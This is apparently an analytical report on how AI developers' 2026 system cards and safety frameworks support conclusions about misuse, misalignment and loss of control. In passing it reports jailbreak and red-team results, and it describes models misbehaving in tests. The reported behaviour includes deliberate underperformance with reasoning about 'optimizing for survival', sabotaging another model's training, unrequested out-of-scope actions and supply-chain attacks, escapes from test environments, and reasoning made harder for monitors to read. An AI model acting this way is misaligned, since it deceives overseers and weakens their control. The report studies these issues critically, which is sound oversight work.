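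Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 illustrate the problem. Its testers spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks in four tasks. They never produced a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they obtained an exploit, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that its policy permits the kind of help Fable 5.1 gave.

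Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing in those four sessions. Measuring how often the second model succeeds at the same tasks without Fable 5.1's contributions would test this prediction directly. Without that test, one could equally read the four sessions as evidence that the public model can give attackers useful help while staying within policy.

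Two other groups had less success. 10a Labs, another testing company, ran over 6,700 prompts without producing anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which builds automated attackers, tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions (whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses) and got useful information from two of the dual-use questions.

One result in the September card also crossed a threshold without leading to a classification. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range for Tier 2 of harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and because the test uses simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made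 the second one before the test. A developer that discounts a high score for these reasons needs a better test ready, or its threshold has no effect.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI has also relied on precaution rather than proof of a capability. In February it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber without claiming definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on internal tests and expert assessments.

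A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability claims neither that the model has the capability nor that it lacks it, so the developer has to justify a release on grounds other than inability. This is a good rule when tests are weak, because uncertainty counts against the developer. Its disadvantage is that outsiders don't learn whether the model has the capability, so they can't tell how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

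By September 3, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, it had moved from doubt to a positive finding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". This finding is more informative than the earlier doubt, and it means the release cannot be read as a claim that Astra lacks the capability.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be open only to a group of testers, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would later expand defensive use. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the launch version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked. It also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into exploits. These scores presumably describe the model without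 the blocks, because a version that blocked exploit creation couldn't have achieved them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product. OpenAI explains that these tests measure only one layer of protection. They therefore measure Astra's trained refusals under attack, whereas Anthropic's 5% figure for Fable 5 measures refusals and classifiers together.

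In one set of tests, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model succeeded only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt within the attacker's budget. This is much stricter than averaging results across attempts. If a model resists 99% of individual attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models in these tests, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in Astra's training.

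Testing refusals separately shows readers how much protection would remain if the classifiers failed or someone found a way around them. It doesn't measure the chance of getting harmful help from the actual product, which should be lower. OpenAI and Anthropic would each give a fuller account by publishing the rates of harmful help with refusals alone and with classifiers added, for the same tasks, along with the score of a version that has neither protection.

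Astra's safeguards also extend to OpenAI's own systems. The company encrypted copies of the model and tightened access to them, which guards against theft of the weights. It also began monitoring all work in which the model uses tools. This monitoring also protects against the model's own misconduct, which is a separate question from whether an outsider can misuse it.

### Comparing the documents

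The table compares what the companies disclosed about each conclusion. "As released" means the version available to ordinary users.

| Conclusion | Without safeguards | As released | Under attack | Does the company state the deciding ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Yes, mostly on a helpful-only version | General tests of harmful requests | No dedicated section in the weapons chapters | Yes, safeguards |
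| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2), June | Yes, on helpful-only and final versions | General tests of harmful requests | No dedicated section in the weapons chapter | Partly. It gives the model's weaknesses, safeguards and a judgment about attackers, but not how much each counts |
| Anthropic, cyber | Yes | How often classifiers flag or block requests, with scores inferred from Opus 4.8 | Yes, by Anthropic and outside groups | Yes, safeguards, although the formal tier is the lower one |
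| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Yes, according to the scores in Android Central | Exploit creation blocked at launch | Yes, for the model without its production safeguards | Yes. It reports a Critical capability and relies on safeguards |

The companies' labels are less comparable than the table suggests. OpenAI classified Astra at its Critical level two days after Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, but this doesn't establish that Astra is more dangerous. OpenAI's definition requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Anthropic's higher tier, Tier 2, requires a model to run entire operations autonomously, including new attacks, and to adapt to keep its access. This seems more demanding, so a model could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

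ExploitBench scores also don't establish whether Mythos 5.1 or Astra is better at producing exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs (54%), and Astra reportedly scored 100%. But Anthropic used a standard set of tools provided by the benchmark's creators and warns that its results may not be comparable with those that other companies obtain under their own conditions. The two scores may also count different things, since a model can earn credit on ExploitBench for partial progress. To compare the models, a regulator would need to run both through the same test, with the same tools and the same safeguards switched off.

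## How disclosures support conclusions about misalignment and loss of control

Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, so conclusions about it depend heavily on what the model tends to do, such as whether it would hide its actions or sabotage its developer's research.

Instead of relying on those tendencies, a developer can argue that its model can't work alone for long enough to do serious damage, or that monitoring would catch it in time. Both arguments became harder to make in 2026, because models now carry out long tasks with little supervision and some have broken out of test environments. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have combined these three grounds in different ways.

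### Anthropic's claims about sabotage

Anthropic describes the threat as a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and misuses it on its own. One example would be a coding agent that misuses its permission to change the company's software. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 both break the company's case into numbered claims.

| Anthropic's claim | What it draws on | Type of claim |
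|---|---|---|
| Prior expectations | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even for research | Propensity |
| Alignment assessment | Tests before release, which found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts | Propensity |
| Inability to undermine the assessment | The model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and how realistic and recognisable the tests are | Inability |

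The inability claim is about whether the model can fool its testers, not whether it can cause harm. Anthropic needs the claim because a model that could deceive its testers might pass the alignment assessment despite having bad intentions. If a later model is reliable at complex tasks, Anthropic should trust the same test results less, even if the model behaves exactly as its predecessor did.

Anthropic's 186-page August risk report includes a formal risk model for misalignment, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report covers capabilities, behaviors and mitigations for each risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that it describes events only up to July 15, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

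### What a "very low" rating rests on

Most readers will see only the misalignment risk rating in a model's system card. Anthropic rated this risk as "very low" for several models in 2026, and the cards' summaries give short reasons.

| Model | Rating | Reasons in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Very low | No more capable than Claude Mythos Preview; for catastrophic risk overall, also current mitigations |
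| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models | Less capable than the larger Opus and Mythos models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5; no new concerning alignment properties; its observed covert capabilities |

The Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 entries come from the cards Anthropic (2026) published in May and June, except for the first rating, which comes from *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the qualification for Opus 5.

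In each case, Anthropic bases its argument on a comparison with a model it has already assessed. This is reasonable for capability, because a model that can do less than its predecessor can usually do less damage. The argument is much weaker for behavior, because *PropensityBench* found that unsafe behavior was largely separate from general capability, so a smaller model could be more deceptive than a larger one. Anthropic partly addresses this for Opus 5 with its separate finding about alignment properties.

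The comparison also sets a high upper limit on Opus 5's capability. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so being "no more capable than Fable 5" does not show that Opus 5 is incapable of causing harm. The Opus 5 rating therefore probably depends mostly on observed behavior. The model's ability to act without being noticed also matters, because a monitor is more useful against a model that is bad at hiding.

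*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of the earlier card. It praises the card's thoroughness but finds that some reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. It argues that the "very low" verdict is more confident than the evidence allows, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic moved its rating to "low". This one-word change could reflect greater capability, worse behavior in tests, or less confidence in the tests and monitoring. Greater capability would justify tighter limits on what the model can access, worse behavior would justify more training or a delay, and doubts about monitoring would justify fixing the monitor first.

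Anthropic could make each of its ratings more informative by also estimating the risk if the alignment assessment were wrong, and the risk if monitoring failed. If the first estimate were much higher than the published rating, readers would know that the rating depends on the model's good behavior. The Code already requires this kind of comparison for mitigations, but not for propensities.

### xAI's limits on answers and dishonesty

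xAI did something unusual and published numerical limits on its models' behavior. Those limits appeared in the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025. They remained in a version dated December 30, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with SB 53. To deploy a system, xAI required that:

- it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a set of biology and chemistry questions;
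- it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie.

The first limit supports a claim about safeguards, because it measures how often refusals and filters let an answer through. It doesn't show what the model could answer without them. It is also less strict than it sounds. If a system answered 5% of restricted queries, and attempts were independent, someone who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%).

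In the December framework, xAI also wrote that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety training data. These refusals are better described as a propensity than a mitigation, because nobody introduced them on purpose. xAI would need to test them under attack as thoroughly as trained refusals before relying on them.

The MASK limit is a weak propensity threshold, since a model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would have passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems right, because a chatbot that misleads a user under pressure is a different problem from an agent that hides its actions from its developer, although both involve dishonesty.

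xAI didn't apply the limit consistently either. For its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, it decided that the MASK results weren't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for coding models, as the same essay points out. Coding agents are also the models most likely to have access to important systems.

xAI (2026) removed these limits in a new version of the framework, effective June 30, 2026, which has no numbers for either. The new version refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without defining the tiers. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires measurable tiers, so it may define them in the version it gives the AI Office. For loss of control, the public version describes human and automated oversight, training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and tests of agents in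 sandboxes. It doesn't specify a result that would stop a release.

A regulator or journalist could have checked whether a new Grok model stayed under the old limits, but the June document contains nothing comparable to check. Dropping the limits also looks like a material change. California requires a published justification for such changes, and the June document doesn't explain this one.

The new version is better in one respect, since its argument rests on safeguards instead of largely on the models' lack of capability. In December, xAI relied on "basic" refusals against cyberattacks because outside tests had placed its models below a human professional. In June, it acknowledged that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring as well as refusals. It still sorted model behaviors into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use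 capabilities, which are close to the three grounds. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports safety-relevant behavior and dual-use capabilities in separate sections.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that this classification triggered a safety requirement OpenAI had ignored. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the dispute as a possible first test of SB 53.

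OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires, in its main table, safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The entry sets no other condition. A neighbouring column explains that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But it describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

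OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had already written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company intended to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

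Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because its less advanced predecessor had already topped autonomous-task benchmarks. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The wording allows some doubt, but the watchdog's reading is somewhat better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry. The argument for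 the other reading is that it makes sense to interpret a safeguard in light of the danger it addresses.

The disagreement matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI's note changed the requirement instead of clarifying it, OpenAI might also have had to publish and justify the change separately. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny any investigation.

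### Did limited autonomy stand in for a safeguard?

It did, and the framework itself allows this on one condition. An appendix lists claims that a developer can make to show that it has dealt with a misaligned model:

| Claim | Ground |
|---|---|
| The model lacks autonomous capability | Inability |
| It applies human values even in new situations | Propensity |
| It follows instructions reliably | Propensity |
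| Human and AI oversight would catch harmful actions | Safeguard |
| It lacks the access or persistence to carry out the harm | Safeguard, by limiting affordances |

The framework lists no safeguard for the first claim because the evidence is a capability test. It calls for evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat model describes. A model with High cyber capability could therefore meet the requirement without monitoring if OpenAI showed that it lacked this autonomy.

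OpenAI used the same argument one step earlier, to conclude that limited autonomy meant it was not required to have misalignment safeguards. It therefore never had to meet the appendix's standard for proving that the model's autonomy was limited. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

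The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular. But it passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis.

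OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently in the same document. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated cyber capability, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under either reading of its framework.

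In February, OpenAI probably could not have supplied evidence of adequate safeguards for internal deployment. It was already monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be enough for a safeguards report. It did think the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. The conclusion about internal use therefore rested on a weakly tested claim of inability, supported by a tentative claim of low propensity. The safeguard that might have made up for the weaknesses of both claims was unfinished.

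In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored an average of 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tests that told it to corrupt another model's training, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo concluded that such gains may reduce confidence in arguments that a model is safe mainly because it is unable to do harm. The tasks were short and the model was instructed to carry out the sabotage, so the scores don't show that it would sabotage anything unprompted or avoid detection.

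After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In its framework, OpenAI also makes a related promise to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases. Neither state law itself requires this, but a promise in a framework published under those laws is binding.

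### How often models went beyond their instructions

Three sets of results from 2026 measured unrequested behavior. In the first, UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of its own evaluations, in which agents had access to the real internet, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | Model | Rate |
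|---|---|---|
| AISI's review, live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| AISI's review, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) |
| AISI's September test, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% of runs |
| AISI's September test, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs |
| Simulation of 54,218 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 34 serious flags (0.06% of tasks) |
| Simulation of 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 serious flags (0.13%, if it had as many tasks) |

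The figures for AISI's September test come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). They are counts of runs in which a model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The figures for the larger simulation come from an article by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

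Astra looks less than half as likely as Sol to misbehave in the larger simulation, but more than four times as likely in AISI's. Both results can be accurate, because most of the larger simulation's 54,218 tasks probably gave the models little reason to overstep, while AISI's scenario was designed around a tempting opportunity. A developer could truthfully publish only the lower figure. Within the larger simulation, Astra had fewer serious flags overall than Sol but searched for credentials more often.

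AISI's September rate also mixes propensity with capability, because it counts completed attacks and leaves out failed attempts. Astra is much better than Sol at cyberattacks, so part of the gap between their rates may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. A separate count of attempts would help to distinguish the two. The combined rate is still relevant to a regulator deciding whether to worry, since successful attacks do the damage.

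In the first set of figures, Sol had one bad run in 35, so its true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The runs also weren't a controlled comparison of the models.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI later acted on a result of this kind. The company reportedly abandoned the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical cyber capability, relying on safeguards. If the report is right, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's tendencies, and its capabilities alone might not have led to that decision.

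The tests that led to the strongest action on propensity in 2026 may never become public. OpenAI doesn't owe a transparency report for a model it has shelved, and any summary of the risks from internal use would be confidential.

### Monitoring that depends on readable reasoning

Because OpenAI can't show that Astra is incapable of harm, and its tests of the model's behavior give conflicting results, much depends on catching bad behavior as it happens. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research environments. According to OpenAI, monitors read Astra's chain of thought when it works as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and can trigger a security response that interrupts it. In February, the company could only review its internal agents' actions afterward.

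This is a real safeguard, but OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, the kind of change that signatories of the Code must report to the AI Office. Apollo had earlier found signs of the problem in GPT-5.3-Codex, where 0.55% of the reasoning text was in non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English around them, so a translation could recover much of the meaning, though a person skimming the transcript might still miss something.

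If monitoring becomes less effective, the conclusion that Astra is safe to use internally would have to depend more on its propensities. OpenAI would then be relying on behavioral tests when it is harder to see why the model behaves as it does. It could directly measure how much less effective monitoring is by having people plant harmful actions in transcripts, some with clear reasoning and some with obscure reasoning, and comparing how many the monitor catches in each group. OpenAI's framework already suggests similar tests with deliberately adversarial agents.

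### Models that recognise a test

The most serious objection to any propensity claim is that a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Developers accept that this can happen. In its December framework, xAI wrote that such a system might change its behavior "intentionally or unintentionally".

There is some evidence that models do this. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on biology and chemistry questions, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain doing so. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo also found that the model's overall rate of covert action was low, so this behavior was only occasional.

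Developers have answered the objection in four main ways:

- **More realistic tests.** xAI says it is working toward natural test environments. Realism helps only until models get better at noticing the remaining differences.
- **Watching real use.** OpenAI monitors its own staff's agents, and xAI points to the public conversations that Grok has on the social network X. A conversation on X says little about an unattended agent with access to company systems, so OpenAI's evidence is more relevant, although it covers only opportunities that have already arisen.
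- **Arguing that the model can't deceive the testers.** Anthropic included evaluation awareness under its claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the alignment assessment. This works while models are unreliable at complex tasks and fails as they improve.
- **Assuming the worst.** OpenAI's framework allows it to replace a test result with a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. OpenAI does something similar with refusals, which it counts as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

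The last answer is the most robust for capability, but it doesn't work for propensity. A developer can assume that a model could do the dangerous task and add safeguards accordingly. If it assumes that the model would misbehave given the chance, it can no longer argue that the model is disinclined to misbehave. It must argue instead that the model is unable to cause the harm or that safeguards would prevent it. For a capable model with imperfect monitoring, that would often mean limiting what the model can access.

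AISI's incidents raise the opposite problem. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi) reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the agents knew they were affecting the real world or thought they were in a fictional exercise. If they thought it was fiction, the 21% rate for Mythos 5 may overstate how often it would overstep when it knew the consequences were real. That would be only limited reassurance, because the actions happened on the live internet, and an agent that mistakes the real world for a test can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about the consequences. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by telling some agents that their environment is real and comparing how often each group oversteps, although the agents might not believe it.
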